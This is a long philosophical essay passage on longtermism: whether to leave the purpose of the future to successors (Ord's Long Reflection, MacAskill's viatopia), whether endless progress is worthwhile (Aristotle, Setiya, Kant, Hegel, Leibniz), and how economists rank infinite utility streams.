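The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an influential version of the proposal in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He suspects that our ideas about value are confused, and that we may not even be able to imagine the best outcomes for humanity. If so, he thinks we should protect and improve our ability to recognise what is valuable and steer towards it, and that the best thing we can leave behind is a humanity with great powers and a tendency to use them wisely.

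Bostrom compares humanity to a rocket in mid-air. A rocket can stand on the launch pad for years and coast through space for even longer, but in mid-air it will soon run out of fuel. If it burned only enough to hover, the fuel would last longer, but the rocket would still crash. It does better to burn fuel faster until it escapes the Earth's gravity. Bostrom thinks we should likewise look for a sustainable trajectory and not simply try to make our present state last.

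The rocket comparison explains why slowing down isn't automatically safe, but people who launch a rocket normally know where it is going. Bostrom is also less neutral about the destination than he sounds. He counts humanity surviving without ever getting close to its greatest feasible technological power as an existential catastrophe. By this definition the Steady Future would probably be a catastrophe, although everyone in it is healthy and has friends. Bostrom could reply that a powerful civilisation can still choose to live as people do in the Steady Future, while those people can never choose the Growing Future. This reply is good only if a powerful civilisation could leave its powers unused.

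The philosopher Toby Ord turns the proposal into a plan in *The Precipice* (2020). Humanity should first reach *existential security*, where the risk of ruining its long-term prospects is low and stays low. It should then take its time to work out which kind of future would be best, a period Ord calls the *Long Reflection*, and only afterwards try to achieve that future. Ord wants the Long Reflection to end in a final answer. This could be the true answer, if moral questions have true answers, or else the answer people would agree on after ideal reflection. If even ideal reflection left them divided, they would look for the best compromise. In a note discussed in the blog post *Reading List Preview* (2022), Ord considers dividing the galaxies among different worldviews.

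Ord guesses that the Long Reflection should last for centuries or more, and EA Forum's *Long reflection* lists other proposals, some of which run to millions of years. A long delay would put some galaxies out of our reach as the Universe expands, but Ord estimates the loss at only about one part in five billion a year, or one part in 500,000 over ten thousand years. The delay would be worse if people lived badly in the meantime. If they lived like the people in the Steady Future and did more philosophy, those ten thousand years would be worth having for their own sake.

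MacAskill has promoted the long reflection too, and now treats it as one form of a more general idea. In *Viatopia* (2026), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, he uses the word for a halfway stage at which society is "on track for a near-best future", even if nobody can yet say what that future will be like. He thinks we can often recognise a good halfway stage without knowing the destination. Lost adventurers know to climb to higher ground, and a teenager with no career in mind knows that a good education will keep her options open.

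MacAskill borrows from Rawls's primary goods to describe *societal primary goods*, which would benefit a society whatever future its people wanted. He suggests these:

- material abundance
- scientific knowledge and technological capability
- the ability to coordinate, so as to avoid war and other competition that leaves people worse off overall
- the ability to gain from trade
- a very low risk of catastrophe

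Much of this list would be just as useful to a tyranny, so MacAskill adds conditions that help a society choose its direction. It should keep many different futures possible and make people more willing and able to reflect on their values. Its public debates should favour better arguments, and its ways of making decisions should help people achieve what they value. All of this should be hard to overturn. Unlike the description of the Growing Future, these conditions give some reason to expect that the society will use its powers well. MacAskill says the list is provisional and promises later essays on what a viatopia would look like in practice.

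MacAskill contrasts his view with *utopianism*, the view that we should work out the ideal society and aim for it. People have been designing ideal societies since Plato's *Republic*, and many of those designs now look horrible. He also contrasts it with *protopianism*, the futurist Kevin Kelly's name for solving the most urgent problems one by one, with no larger plan. The philosopher Karl Popper had earlier called this *piecemeal engineering*. MacAskill sees much merit in this approach, but not as a way to handle the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in every field. Many huge problems would then arrive at once, and people would have to decide, for example, whether to speed AI up to cure diseases sooner or slow it down to gain wisdom and security.

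But the failure of past utopias should also make us careful about waystations. Plato thought he knew where society should go and also that philosophers should lead it there. MacAskill's list commits us to less, so it is less likely to be badly wrong, but we still need a way to discover mistakes in it. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, suggest something between MacAskill and Popper. Since nobody can predict much about the distant future, they don't want a blueprint for its institutions. They would rather have institutions that experiment and learn from the results, and so are "better at getting better".

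### What has to go right

Anyone who leaves the purpose of the future to our successors is relying on four premises:

- *Knowledge*. Our successors will know more than we do about what is valuable.
- *Motivation*. They will act on what they know.
- *Power*. They will be able to.
- *Openness*. Our choices in the meantime won't close off the good options.

Suppose that if we picked an aim for the future today, we would have a 0.3 chance of picking the right one and achieving it. If we wait, our successors will find the right aim with probability 0.9 and, if they find it, act on it with probability *c*. Assume for now that they have the power to achieve it and that the good options are still open. Waiting then succeeds with probability 0.9*c*, which is more than 0.3 only if *c* is more than one third. If *c* is lower than that, we do better to act now, even though our successors are more likely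 to find the right aim.

If we also doubt that our successors will have the power, or that the options will still be open, we have to multiply by those probabilities too. If motivation, power and openness are equally likely, each given the ones before it, waiting is better only if each has a probability above about 0.69. At 0.65 each, waiting succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.65³, or about 0.25, and acting now is better.

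Humanity also has to survive the period of reflection. If the risk of existential catastrophe stayed at 1 per cent a century, humanity would have only about a 37 per cent chance of completing ten thousand years of reflection, and *c* would have to be above 0.91. *What is existential security* reproduces a passage in which Ord imagines cutting the risk by a tenth every century. The chance that the catastrophe never came would then be better than 90 per cent, and *c* would only have to exceed about 0.37. So it makes sense for Ord to put security before reflection.

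These figures treat every failure as equally bad. Say *c* is 0.5, so waiting succeeds with probability 0.45, but it also brings a chance *d* of a future as bad as success would be good. The expected value of waiting is 0.45 − *d*, which beats 0.3 only if *d* is below 0.15. (If acting now could also lead to disaster, we have to compare the two chances.)

It may be impossible to make the future safe and keep every option open. Another version of EA Forum's *Long reflection* includes the objection that security and reflection can't be separate stages, because we often have to trade safety against open options. For example, a world government strong enough to stop anyone from building a plague might also be strong enough to decide what people may discuss. Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, raises a similar worry about MacAskill's suggestion that people might enhance their own intelligence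 before they reflect. Whether humans should alter themselves like this is one of the main questions for the Long Reflection, but they would have already answered it before the reflection began.

Waiting can close off options too. A girl who puts off gymnastics until she is eighteen, to avoid committing too early, will never be an Olympic gymnast. Institutions also tend to outlast the reasons for them. Schmidt and Barrett mention the American constitution, which still limits what people can decide more than two centuries after it was written. They also mention that a dictator with AI surveillance and a greatly extended life could hold power for a very long time.

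Avoiding disasters is not enough either. In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Guive Assadi ask why we should worry only about drastic losses of humanity's potential, when smaller improvements to its course might be worth more in expectation. If so, a society could avoid every existential catastrophe and still leave its successors much worse choices than it could have.

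### Would successors act on what they knew?

In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) examine the premise about motivation. They argued elsewhere that near-best futures are rare, so people are unlikely to reach one while pursuing something else, such as their own interests. But people can hit a rare target if they aim at it. The essay gives the example of aeroplanes, which are common because people set out to build them, even though very few ways of shaping metal produce one.

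Much therefore depends on whether people with power will aim at the best future. Moorhouse and MacAskill call the hopeful case *WAM-convergence* (widespread, accurate and motivational convergence), in which most people with power come to understand what makes a future good and care enough to pursue it.

They doubt that this will happen, whether or not there are moral truths that hold independently of what anyone thinks. If there are, the correct view may be too strange to move anybody. A politician might find no fault in a careful proof that the best use of a galaxy is to fill it with blissful creatures the size of shrimps, and still go back to campaigning for better schools. If there are no such truths, the right aim depends on the values that people start from, and people who start from very different values are unlikely to arrive at the same highly specific ones, however long they reflect.

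Moorhouse and MacAskill see more hope in trade. Suppose a tenth of the population wants to put the distant galaxies to the best possible use, while everyone else mainly wants a pleasant life near home. The minority could trade its share of the nearby stars for the galaxies, and both sides would get most of what they want. The probability *c* could therefore be high even if few people care about the right aim, as long as those few can make bargains and rely on others to keep them.

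People can make threats as well as offers. A ruthless group could threaten to create billions of suffering beings unless the minority hands over its galaxies, and the more the minority cares about suffering, the better the threat works. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that threats could wipe out the gains from trade or leave things worse than before. But they think there are good arguments against the extreme view that the future, if humanity survives, has an expected value close to zero.

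### Options that bad successors won't use

Some people use option value to argue that we should prevent extinction even if we aren't sure that the future will be good. Nobody can undo extinction, but if humanity survives and the future turns out badly, our successors can still choose extinction then. Winston Oswald-Drummond replies in *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* that the people in a terrible future are the least likely to do this. If they could reflect carefully, agree on what was best and do it, their world probably wouldn't be so terrible.

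Say there is a 0.6 chance that good successors will control the future and make it worth 100, and a 0.4 chance that bad ones will and make it worth −200. The expected value of survival is 60 − 80 = −20. If all successors would end a future that was worse than nothing, the −200 would become 0 and the expected value would rise to 60. But the bad successors won't end it, and the good ones would rarely need to, so the expected value stays at −20.

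Oswald-Drummond quotes Lukas Gloor, who says that most future suffering would probably come from accidents that pass a point of no return, not from choices people make after years of careful thought. Oswald-Drummond also quotes Anthony DiGiovanni, who says that once civilisations have settled distant parts of space, they may be too far apart to coordinate on anything. Gloor still gives option value some weight, because careful successors may discover considerations nobody has thought of yet.

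None of this is a reason to want extinction, and Oswald-Drummond doesn't suggest it is. He thinks we should put some effort into making the future better if humanity survives. A reader complained that his title implies option value never matters, when he objects only to using it as an argument against extinction. Viatopia does better against this objection, because MacAskill wants to improve the people who will have the options as well as keep the options open.

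But to improve our successors, we have to decide now which traits good successors need, which is part of the question we hoped to leave to them. Reflection alone isn't enough. Another reader imagines beings who want to fill the Universe with paperclips and hold a Long Reflection on whether the paperclips should be green or blue. The same reader worries that even thoughtful humans might endorse harsh retribution or risk enormous suffering for enormous goods. We can safely rule out cruelty and indifference to suffering, but whether wrongdoers deserve to suffer is the kind of question we might want our successors' advice on.

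### Learning or merely changing

Our successors may disagree with us because they have learned something, as the premise about knowledge assumes, or only because their values have changed. Suppose everyone took a pill that made them love war. They would then see our love of peace as a childish mistake, and their new view would seem as obvious to them as ours does to us. *Reading List Preview* distinguishes moral progress, in which people learn something, from mere moral "motion", in which their values only change, and argues that we can't tell the two apart unless we already have some moral knowledge.

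This seems right, but we may not need to know the answers in advance, because we can look at how people came to change their minds. As Ord points out in *The Precipice*, an idea can spread for many reasons besides being true, though truth counts for more where people debate rigorously. We have more reason to think people learned something if the new view won because its supporters had better arguments than if it won because they had more children or better weapons.

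We can also ask whether the change would have made sense to people beforehand. Many defenders of slavery relied on false beliefs about the people they enslaved, so opponents could use standards the defenders already accepted to show them they were wrong. Nobody could have given peaceful people a reason of this kind for taking the pill. People who have learned something can also usually explain their earlier mistake. A chess player who has improved can explain why her old move looked strong and how it loses, whereas a player who has only grown bored with an opening can't say what was wrong with it.

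Societies with no contact coming to the same view would be further evidence. Imagine that there are ten possible moral views and that two such societies each settle on one. If their values merely drift, and every view is equally likely, they agree 10 per cent of the time. If each has an 80 per cent chance of learning the correct view, they agree about 64 per cent of the time. Agreement is therefore more than six times as likely if they are learning. But if both societies were founded by the same people, or learned their ethics from the same books, they might agree because they share a mistake.

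All these tests are harder to apply to the goods Parfit had in mind. If we can't imagine a good, we may be unable to follow the argument for it, and our successors might have to change us before we could follow it. We would then have to trust the judgement of people whose minds had already changed.

### Whether to become a vampire

The philosopher L. A. Paul examines this problem for individuals in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences, such as tasting durian for the first time, teach us something we couldn't have learned in any other way. Some also change what we care about most, and Paul calls an experience that does both *transformative*. Having a child can be transformative in this sense. Paul also imagines that you have a chance to become a vampire. Your friends have all done it, and they tell you that it's wonderful but that no human can understand what it is like.

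Paul thinks we can't make this choice in the usual way, by imagining how each life would feel and choosing the one we would prefer. We don't know how a vampire's life feels, and we don't know whether to judge it by our present preferences or by those we would have afterwards. The friends' enthusiasm doesn't settle the matter, since the people who took the war pill would be enthusiastic too.

Her solution is to choose instead by whether you want to discover what being a vampire is like and who you would become. This could be a sensible way to decide whether to become a parent, but it helps less with the Growing Future, because we would be dead long before anyone discovered what it was like. A wish to find out also can't be enough by itself, or it would be reasonable to have yourself tortured out of curiosity.

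We can sometimes know that an experience is good without knowing what it is like. Someone born without a sense of smell can tell that other people enjoy the smell of roses. Similarly, we could have evidence that our successors' lives would be good if we expected them to be free from pain, to choose their activities freely and to have no wish to give those activities up. This evidence would be weaker for stranger successors, because we would be less sure what their choices and reports meant.

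### From one aspirant to many generations

The American philosopher Agnes Callard thinks that people more often acquire new values gradually than all at once. In *Aspiration* (2018), she describes a student who takes a class in classical music because she wants to learn to love it. For now, the student has to promise herself chocolate to stay awake. If someone asks why she is listening, "for the chocolate" would be true but incomplete. She is also listening for the sake of something in the music that she can't properly hear yet, and she knows that her idea of it is inadequate.

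Callard calls reasons of this kind *proleptic*, because they anticipate reasons that the student will fully grasp only later. They help with an old puzzle about how people can change their own values. If the student's love of music follows from what she already valued, it isn't new, but if it doesn't follow, it seems to have happened to her without being her achievement. Callard replies that we can understand the student's early efforts through the value she is trying to acquire, and that the person she hopes to become provides the standard for judging them.

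One person can rationally pursue a good that she only partly understands, provided that she goes on learning about it. It is less clear that humanity can. MacAskill has compared humanity to an imprudent teenager whose choices will shape the rest of her life. A writer in The Philosopher objects that this is an allegory and not an argument, because it makes what we owe to other people look like something we owe to ourselves. A teenager who gives up her evenings to study will have the career herself, but when a generation gives something up for the distant future, the results go to other people, who may not want them.

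Something like aspiration can pass from one lifetime to another. When William Harvey worked out in the seventeenth century how blood circulates, he couldn't have imagined molecular biology. But he partly grasped the good of understanding living things, and his successors understood what he was trying to do, corrected him and taught others. This is more like one aspiration than a series of unrelated projects because each generation learned from the one before and could say how it had improved on it. If the successors in the Growing Future had replaced us without ever taking an interest in anything we were trying to do, we could hardly say their achievements fulfilled our aspiration.

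The music student also has a teacher who already loves the music. Nobody has yet reached the goods that Parfit hoped for, so nobody can teach us to appreciate them. We might still learn to, since somebody had to be the first to love string quartets, and people got there by small steps from songs and dances. But a student can also trust her future self too much. If she realises in the third week that she is only learning to sound cultured, she can leave the class. A civilisation that defers to its successors needs a similar way to notice that it is going wrong, and turning back is one of the options it would have to keep open.

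If each generation only passes the question on, the last would have spent its time preparing for successors who never came, like someone collecting train tickets that she can only exchange for other tickets. Callard's student is better off, because even in the third week she hears something worth hearing, though she misses most of it.

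## Activities and histories that have no end point

Callard's music student will never finish listening to music, but nobody would call her class a failure for that, because listening isn't something people finish. A train journey that never reaches its destination is a failure, even if the view is good. Since both are endless, whether an endless history would be worth having depends on whether it is more like listening to music or more like the train journey.

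### Processes and complete activities

Aristotle distinguishes two kinds of activity in the ninth book of his *Metaphysics*. A *kinesis*, or process, is incomplete. While a woman is building a house, she hasn't yet built it, and once she has built it, she is no longer building. Losing weight is another example. An *energeia*, such as seeing, thinking or living well, is a complete activity. As soon as someone is seeing a tree, she has seen it, and she can look at it for an hour without getting any nearer to an end point.

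The philosopher Kieran Setiya (2014), in *The Midlife Crisis*, uses a similar distinction to explain why people can succeed at everything they try and still find their lives empty. He later expanded the paper into a book, *Midlife* (2017). A *telic* activity aims at an end point that completes it, such as walking home. An *atelic* one, such as going for a walk, has no such point. Someone on a walk will eventually stop, but she won't have completed anything by stopping. (Aristotle confusingly lists walking as a process, and Setiya follows the scholar Aryeh Kosman in supposing that he meant walking from one place to another.)

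Setiya thinks there is something self-defeating about telic projects. A project gives someone's days a purpose, but she pursues it by trying to finish it, and once she does, it can no longer guide her. He says it is "as if you were to make friends for the sake of saying goodbye". His example is a scientist who believes that discovery matters for its own sake. She solves one problem after another and begins to wonder what all this work amounts to. Living forever wouldn't help, since she would only have more problems to solve. Nor would a final theory that answered every question, because then she would have nothing to do.

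Setiya takes the idea from Arthur Schopenhauer, who thought life swings between the pain of wanting things and the boredom of having them. Setiya finds this too gloomy, since a scientist may enjoy working towards a solution. But he agrees that success takes away what she was living for.

This is a claim about purpose, not value. If a diplomat ends a war, the peace is still good after her work is over, and it would be very odd for her to regret it because she had nothing left to do. Many projects also leave something that people go on enjoying, as when a family lives for decades in a house that took a year to build. Setiya accepts that finished projects can have final value, and that looking back on them with pleasure is itself an atelic activity. So a history made up only of completed projects could contain a great deal of good, though its people might feel that something was missing.

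John Stuart Mill had devoted himself to reforming the world, but at twenty he asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he wanted came about at once, and realised he wouldn't. Setiya thinks the trouble was that Mill treated reform as a task to finish and put aside. Mill recovered partly by reading Wordsworth, whose poems gave him a pleasure that didn't depend on anything being wrong with the world.

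The Steady Future is close to the world Mill was imagining. Its people have few great evils left to fight, and they spend their time on friends, music and children, pursuits that are mostly atelic. Parfit's successors may need such pursuits too, because preventing most human suffering is a task like Mill's, and once they finished it they would have to look for something else to live for.

### What kind of activity is endless progress?

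A mathematician who proves one theorem after another could have several aims at once. Proving any single theorem is telic. If she wants to know every mathematical truth, her whole career is telic too. Setiya classes projects of this sort, such as listing all the prime numbers, as telic because they aim at completion, even though they can never be completed. But if she wants to do mathematics, she is already doing it, and no theorem will complete that aim.

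Improvement is ambiguous in the same way. A chess player who is improving has already improved, so improving passes Aristotle's test for a complete activity. Becoming a perfect player fails the test, because someone who is still becoming perfect isn't perfect yet.

A history is therefore atelic because of what the people in it want, not merely because it never stops. Setiya's scientist might never stop either, and her trouble is that she has one telic project after another. Setiya advises her to solve problems in order to be at work on science, instead of working only to solve problems. Dewey thought of education in much this way when he denied that it had an end beyond itself. The description of the Growing Future would fit successors who are happily at work, who hurry from project to project, or who chase a perfection they can never reach.

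### Kant and Hegel against endless progress

In *The End of All Things* (1794, quoted in McCloughan's *Kant's Theory of Progress*, 2003), Immanuel Kant imagines an immortal person who gets better for ever. Each state she reaches is an ill compared with the better one ahead, so her future is an endless series of ills. Kant allows that a greater good may outweigh them, but he says she could never be content, because she could be content only if she thought she would some day reach the final end.

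Kant is wrong to infer that a state is an ill because it is worse than the next one. A warm day doesn't become cold because tomorrow will be warmer. Suppose one person's wellbeing is 100 this year, 101 next year and so on for ever, while another person is in agony that eases a little each year but never goes away. Both are always worse off than they will be a year later, so by Kant's reasoning both face an endless series of ills. Yet the first has a wonderful life and the second a dreadful one. If we instead compared each year with the year before, the same reasoning would make both lives an endless series of goods.

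Kant's point about contentment is harder to dismiss. Someone who would settle for nothing short of perfection would always be dissatisfied. But people can keep improving without insisting on perfection. A violinist may hear faults in her playing every day for fifty years and be glad that she still has something to work on.

Kant's immortal person can also remember every stage and look forward to the next. No member of a civilisation can do this if each generation dies. McCloughan asks who would feel the dissatisfaction if humanity kept improving for ever. The only candidate is humanity itself, considered as a single person, and neither Kant nor his critic J. G. Herder believed in such a person.

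Kant was fairly comfortable with endless progress in history. Replying to Herder in 1785, he compared it to a curve that keeps approaching a line without meeting it. He said that the destiny of the human race was incessant progress, and that the fulfilment of this destiny was only an idea, though a very useful one for directing our efforts. But he sometimes wrote as if people need to imagine a completion. McCloughan guesses that this is because they identify with the species and want for it the contentment they want for themselves.

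Herder thought that progress of this kind would be like the punishment of Tantalus, who stood in a pool that drained away whenever he bent to drink. McCloughan replies that each step of progress is a real gain, whereas Tantalus never got to drink. A generation that wipes out smallpox, for example, has achieved something even if other diseases remain.

G. W. F. Hegel objected that endless progress never gets anywhere. In *Part One of the Encyclopedia of Philosophical Sciences*, he describes a *wrong infinity*, in which we endlessly set a limit, pass it and find another. He thought endless space was merely tedious, because the same thing keeps happening, though astronomers called it too sublime for the mind to take in. Anyone who tries to escape the finite by always going further is, he says, only running away, and "the man who flees is not yet free". In the *Science of Logic*, he calls infinite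 progress a contradiction that people present as the ultimate solution.

McCloughan thinks Hegel misdescribes Kant. Hegel's description fits a sum like 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which has no limit. Kant's progress is more like 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which approaches 2. This is a fair defence of Kant, but it doesn't work for the Growing Future. The successors there have no stated goal to approach, and if their powers grow by a constant percentage, each century adds more than the last.

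The complaint about tedium is still too quick, because whether the Growing Future would be tedious depends on what the successors find. Counting is tedious because each step is like the one before, but a woman who reads a new novel every month reads something different each time. Hegel's remark about running away is more useful. Someone who moves every year because she can't bear the house she is in isn't getting what she needs, even if each house is bigger than the last. The successors would be like her if they kept increasing their powers only because they were never satisfied with the powers they had.

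Hegel contrasts the wrong infinity with a true one, which is "at home with itself in its other". It is hard to say what this would mean for a society. Part of the idea seems close to Aristotle's complete activity, which doesn't have to reach an end point because its goal is already present in it.

### Leibniz and Lessing on the search

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz took nearly the opposite view to Kant. In a short text that Donald Rutherford translated as *On the Continually Increasing Perfection of the World* (2014), he says that staying in one state, however elevated, would bring only a stupor, and that happiness requires perpetual progress to new pleasures and new perfections. *Leibniz's Passionate Knowledge* (2016) starts from a similar passage in his *Principles of Nature and Grace*, where he says that a joy so complete that it left us nothing to desire would dull the mind. Leibniz also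 believes that the world as a whole keeps getting more perfect, since it would have no purpose if it went round in a cycle. Hegel, by contrast, pictured true infinity as a circle and false infinity as an endless straight line.

People's lives in the Steady Future can change a great deal while their society's powers stay level. A girl born in the nine-thousandth century still has to learn to talk. She will fall in love for the first time and hear music that is new to her, though billions of people have heard it before. So even if Leibniz is right about happiness, the Steady Future need not be a million years of stupor. His claim, like Kant's, is about what a single mind would feel as it went on and on, and nobody in the Steady Future lives for a million years. The claim would be a better objection to a future in which the same people lived that long.

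Leibniz asks for new perfections as well as new pleasures, but new pleasures alone might prevent the stupor. Someone who hears a different string quartet every week has plenty of variety, even if composers stopped improving long ago.

Lessing valued the search for truth above having it. In *Eine Duplik* (1778), part of a dispute about the Resurrection, he imagines God holding all truth in his right hand and, in his left, only the drive to search for it, with the certainty of always being wrong. Lessing says he would humbly choose the left. He thinks that possessing truth makes people lazy and proud, while searching for it enlarges their powers.

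Few people would choose the search for truth over the truth itself on somebody else's behalf. If a child is ill and the truth includes a cure, her parents will want the truth. Lessing's choice is more attractive when the truth matters mainly because it is interesting, such as how stars form. Even then, going wrong for ever is a serious drawback, and it isn't clear that such a search would count as progress. Lessing also couldn't search for the truth without wanting to find it, so the search he values depends on his caring about the truth he turned down.

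### Whether an activity needs an aim

In the Greek myth, the gods condemn Sisyphus to roll a stone up a hill forever, and it rolls back down every time it nears the top. The American philosopher Richard Taylor, in *Good and Evil* (1970), describes two variations. In one, the stones stay at the top and Sisyphus builds a beautiful temple that lasts. In the other, he builds nothing, but the gods take pity on him and give him an overwhelming desire to roll stones.

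Taylor doubts that the temple would help for long, because once Sisyphus had finished it, he would have nothing to do but look at it and would be endlessly bored. He concludes that the meaning of a life comes from our wanting to do the things we do, not from anything we leave behind.

The new desire makes rolling stones an atelic activity, one with no end point. The original Sisyphus always fails because he wants the stone to stay at the top, but the new one always has what he wants, which is to be rolling stones. His life is surely better for him, since he now enjoys it, but his enjoyment doesn't show that rolling stones is a good thing to do. If the stone flattened a village every time it came down, his enjoyment would not make up for the harm to the villagers.

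We usually think that work gets its value from what it achieves. In *On the Usefulness of Final Ends* (1992), Harry Frankfurt adds that a goal is also useful because it gives us something worthwhile to do. People want useful work partly for its own sake, and without any goals they would soon be bored. So when we choose a goal, we should consider what pursuing it would be like as well as what reaching it would bring. If two goals are equally worth reaching, but one takes the push of a button and the other takes years of absorbing work, the second may give us a better life.

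It doesn't follow that any goal is worth pursuing. A cancer researcher who only wanted to keep busy would have no reason to prefer a real laboratory to a convincing fake. Her work is worthwhile partly because it is useful, and it is useful only because it matters whether patients live. Making the cure harder to find would give her more to do, but it would be bad for the patients.

Setiya is tempted by the thought that in an ideal life we could treat every telic project purely as a means to atelic activities, though he says he has a good deal of self-doubt about it. The researcher is a long way from such a life, because her patients need her to find the cure, not just to spend time looking for it. Even in an ideal life, people would need projects, because friends who spend time together have to do something, such as cook a meal or play cards.

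People who play games can choose a goal for the sake of pursuing it. Bernard Suits, in *The Grasshopper* (1978), defines playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer who wants the ball in the hole could carry it there by hand, but she accepts rules against this because they make it possible to play golf. C. Thi Nguyen, in *Games: Agency as Art* (2020), distinguishes playing because you want to win from *striving play*, in which you want to win only so that you can enjoy the struggle. A striving player still has to try to win. Falling over is the funniest part of Twister, for example, but it is funny only if everyone is trying to stay up.

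Games therefore suggest that an activity can need an aim even when the aim has no value apart from the activity. A golfer tries to get the ball into the hole, but having it there doesn't make the world better. Unlike Taylor's Sisyphus, she chose her goal and can drop it when she goes home. This freedom is easy to lose, and Nguyen warns that a simple score can replace people's own values. For example, someone may buy a step counter to improve her health and end up caring mainly about the number of steps.

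Suits imagines a utopia in which machines meet every need and scientists have discovered everything. Anyone who still wanted to build houses would have to refuse the machines' help, and anyone who wanted to do science would have to avoid looking up the answers, so both activities would become games. Suits's hero, the Grasshopper, thinks playing games is the ideal life, but he fears that most people wouldn't find life worth living unless they believed they were doing something useful.

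The successors in the Growing Future might increase their powers the way climbers look for higher mountains. If they enjoyed it and could stop when they wanted to, that would be a good reason to do it. But their enjoyment wouldn't entitle them to put anyone else at risk, just as climbers may not drag unwilling people up a mountain.

### Products, activity and improvement

An endless process might be worthwhile because of what it produces, because of the activity itself, or because things keep getting better. We can test these possibilities by changing the two futures.

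Suppose the successors in the Growing Future did no work, and a machine gave each generation every cure, theorem and building they would otherwise have produced. If only products mattered, nothing would be lost. That seems right for cures, but it is less clear for theorems, since nobody would have had the pleasure of working them out. Either way, we don't know whether the Growing Future's products would be good, whereas the Steady Future's more modest products include music and whatever keeps its people healthy.

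Suppose instead that the successors work at things they love, but a fire destroys the results every night. Their days would still contain something good, just as a game of chess can be worth playing even though the players put the pieces away afterwards. But people in the Steady Future can also play chess, sing and bring up children without any growth in their powers. If the activity is what matters, growth helps only with activities that depend on it.

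Discovery is the best candidate for a good that favors the Growing Future. People in the Steady Future can write new songs and perhaps prove useless theorems, but they can't be the first to cure a disease, since that would increase their powers. Someone who thinks discovering a thing is much better than learning it from others therefore has a reason to prefer the Growing Future, provided she also assumes that the successors can find their discoveries exciting, or are at least conscious of making them.

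To test whether improvement itself adds value, we have to hold everything else equal. Suppose that in one century, lives in the Growing Future are exactly as good as those in the Steady Future, and people's activities are equally absorbing. It is hard to see why that century should be better in the Growing Future merely because the one before was worse and the one after will be better. Its people may be more hopeful, but their hope is part of how good their lives are, so we have already counted it.

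Many people prefer a life that gets better to one with the same contents in the opposite order. But a person lives through their whole life and can look back on it, whereas nobody lives through a million years of history. If improvement had much value of its own, the founders of a civilisation would have a reason to begin it badly so that it could improve more. Setiya remarks that it would be insane to foster suffering and injustice to create a need for moral reform, and it would be no saner to foster them so that conditions could improve later.

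Someone might still give improvement a little weight, perhaps enough to break a tie. But to count it in favour of the Growing Future, they would have to show that something besides the successors' powers gets better there.

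## Adding up the value of a process that never stops

Anyone who judges futures by their goods has to add up what each history contains, but the totals can't always rank endless histories. An endless history worth 1 unit per century has an infinite total, and so does one worth 1,000 units per century. Adding up therefore can't show that the second history is better, though it obviously is. The Steady Future avoids this problem because it ends after a million years, but the Growing Future has no stated end.

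### Rules for ranking endless streams

Economists who study long-run growth often represent a history as a stream of numbers, one for the value of each period. Two such streams can be compared in several ways:

- By *total*, we add up all the periods and prefer the larger sum.
- By *long-run average*, we add up the first *T* periods, divide by *T*, and see what number the result approaches as *T* grows. We prefer the stream with the higher number.
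- By *overtaking*, we keep a running total for each stream. One stream is better if its running total moves ahead at some point and then stays ahead for ever.

| Stream A | Stream B | Better by total | Better by long-run average | Better by overtaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, … | 2, 2, 2, 2, … | both infinite | B | B |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, … | 5, 1, 1, 1, … | both infinite | tie | B |
| 3, 0, 0, 0, … | 5, 0, 0, 0, … | B | tie | B |
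| 2, 2, 2, 2, … | 3, 0, 4, 0, 4, 0, … | both infinite | tie | no ranking |

These rules never rank two streams in opposite orders, but some leave more pairs unranked than others. The long-run average is unaffected by anything that doesn't last. It therefore makes a million years of torture followed by endless happiness as good as endless happiness from the start, which is very hard to believe.

Overtaking does better here because the million bad years put the first stream permanently behind. The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker proposed the rule in 1965, according to Shiell's *Population, Impartiality and Sustainability in the Neoclassical Growth Model* (2005). But overtaking can't rank the streams in the last row of the table. Their running totals are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 3, 3, 7, 7, so the lead switches every period. Mathematicians have proved that a complete and impartial ranking of endless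 streams exists, but Shiell notes that the proofs give no way of writing it down, so nobody can use it to make choices.

Overtaking also depends on the order of events. Compare 1, 0, 1, 0, … with 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, …. Each stream contains infinitely many good periods and infinitely many empty ones, so we could turn one into the other by moving periods around. A principle called *anonymity* holds that it makes no difference who gets what, which implies that the streams are equally good. But the first stream's running total is higher from period 5 on, so overtaking ranks it above the second. This may not be a serious fault in a rule for judging histories, because it seems reasonable to care how often good centuries come. But someone who accepts overtaking for this reason can't also say that the timing of goods never matters.

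### Why it always pays to wait

We may not know what to do even if we have a rule that ranks every pair of options correctly. Suppose a society has 1 unit of some stock, such as seed corn or machines, and whatever it doesn't use doubles each period. If it uses the whole stock at time *t*, it gets 2^*t* units, which is 1,024 at time 10 and 2,048 at time 11. Whatever date the society picks, the next would have been better, but if it always waits, it gets nothing.

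The philosopher John Pollock gave a more cheerful example in 1983, which Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reprints. An ordinary fine wine improves but eventually goes bad, while a bottle of EverBetter Wine keeps improving for ever. Each evening its owner has a good reason to wait until tomorrow, but if she always waits, she will never taste it. Unless she enjoys keeping a cellar for its own sake, she would have done better to drink it on any evening.

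If she knows she will die, she can drink the wine while she still has time. A society with a known last period can likewise use all its stock at the end, though this may be unfair to everyone who lived earlier. The best plan is to use the stock at time 10 if the horizon is 10 periods, and at time 1,000 if it is 1,000. The best date keeps moving back as the horizon gets longer. With no horizon, the same reasoning leads to never using the stock, which is the worst plan available. So we can't always work out what an endless society should do by solving the problem for longer and longer finite ones.

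The economist Tjalling Koopmans (1965), in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, found the same problem in a standard growth model. His society divides its output between consumption and investment, and its population grows at a constant rate. If it saves for long enough, people can consume some of the capital in what he later called a *splurge*. When everyone's enjoyment counts equally, a later splurge is worth more because more people share it, and the population grows without limit. While it waits, the society has to invest enough to maintain the capital per person. As Shiell explains, it is always better to delay a little longer, so in the limit everything goes into savings and the splurge never happens.

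The model does have an optimal path if each generation counts equally, whatever its size, but then a person born into a large generation counts for less than one born into a small generation. The alternative is to give less weight to later enjoyment, which favours people who live earlier. Koopmans took this to mean that the open-endedness of the future puts "mathematical limits on the autonomy of ethical thought".

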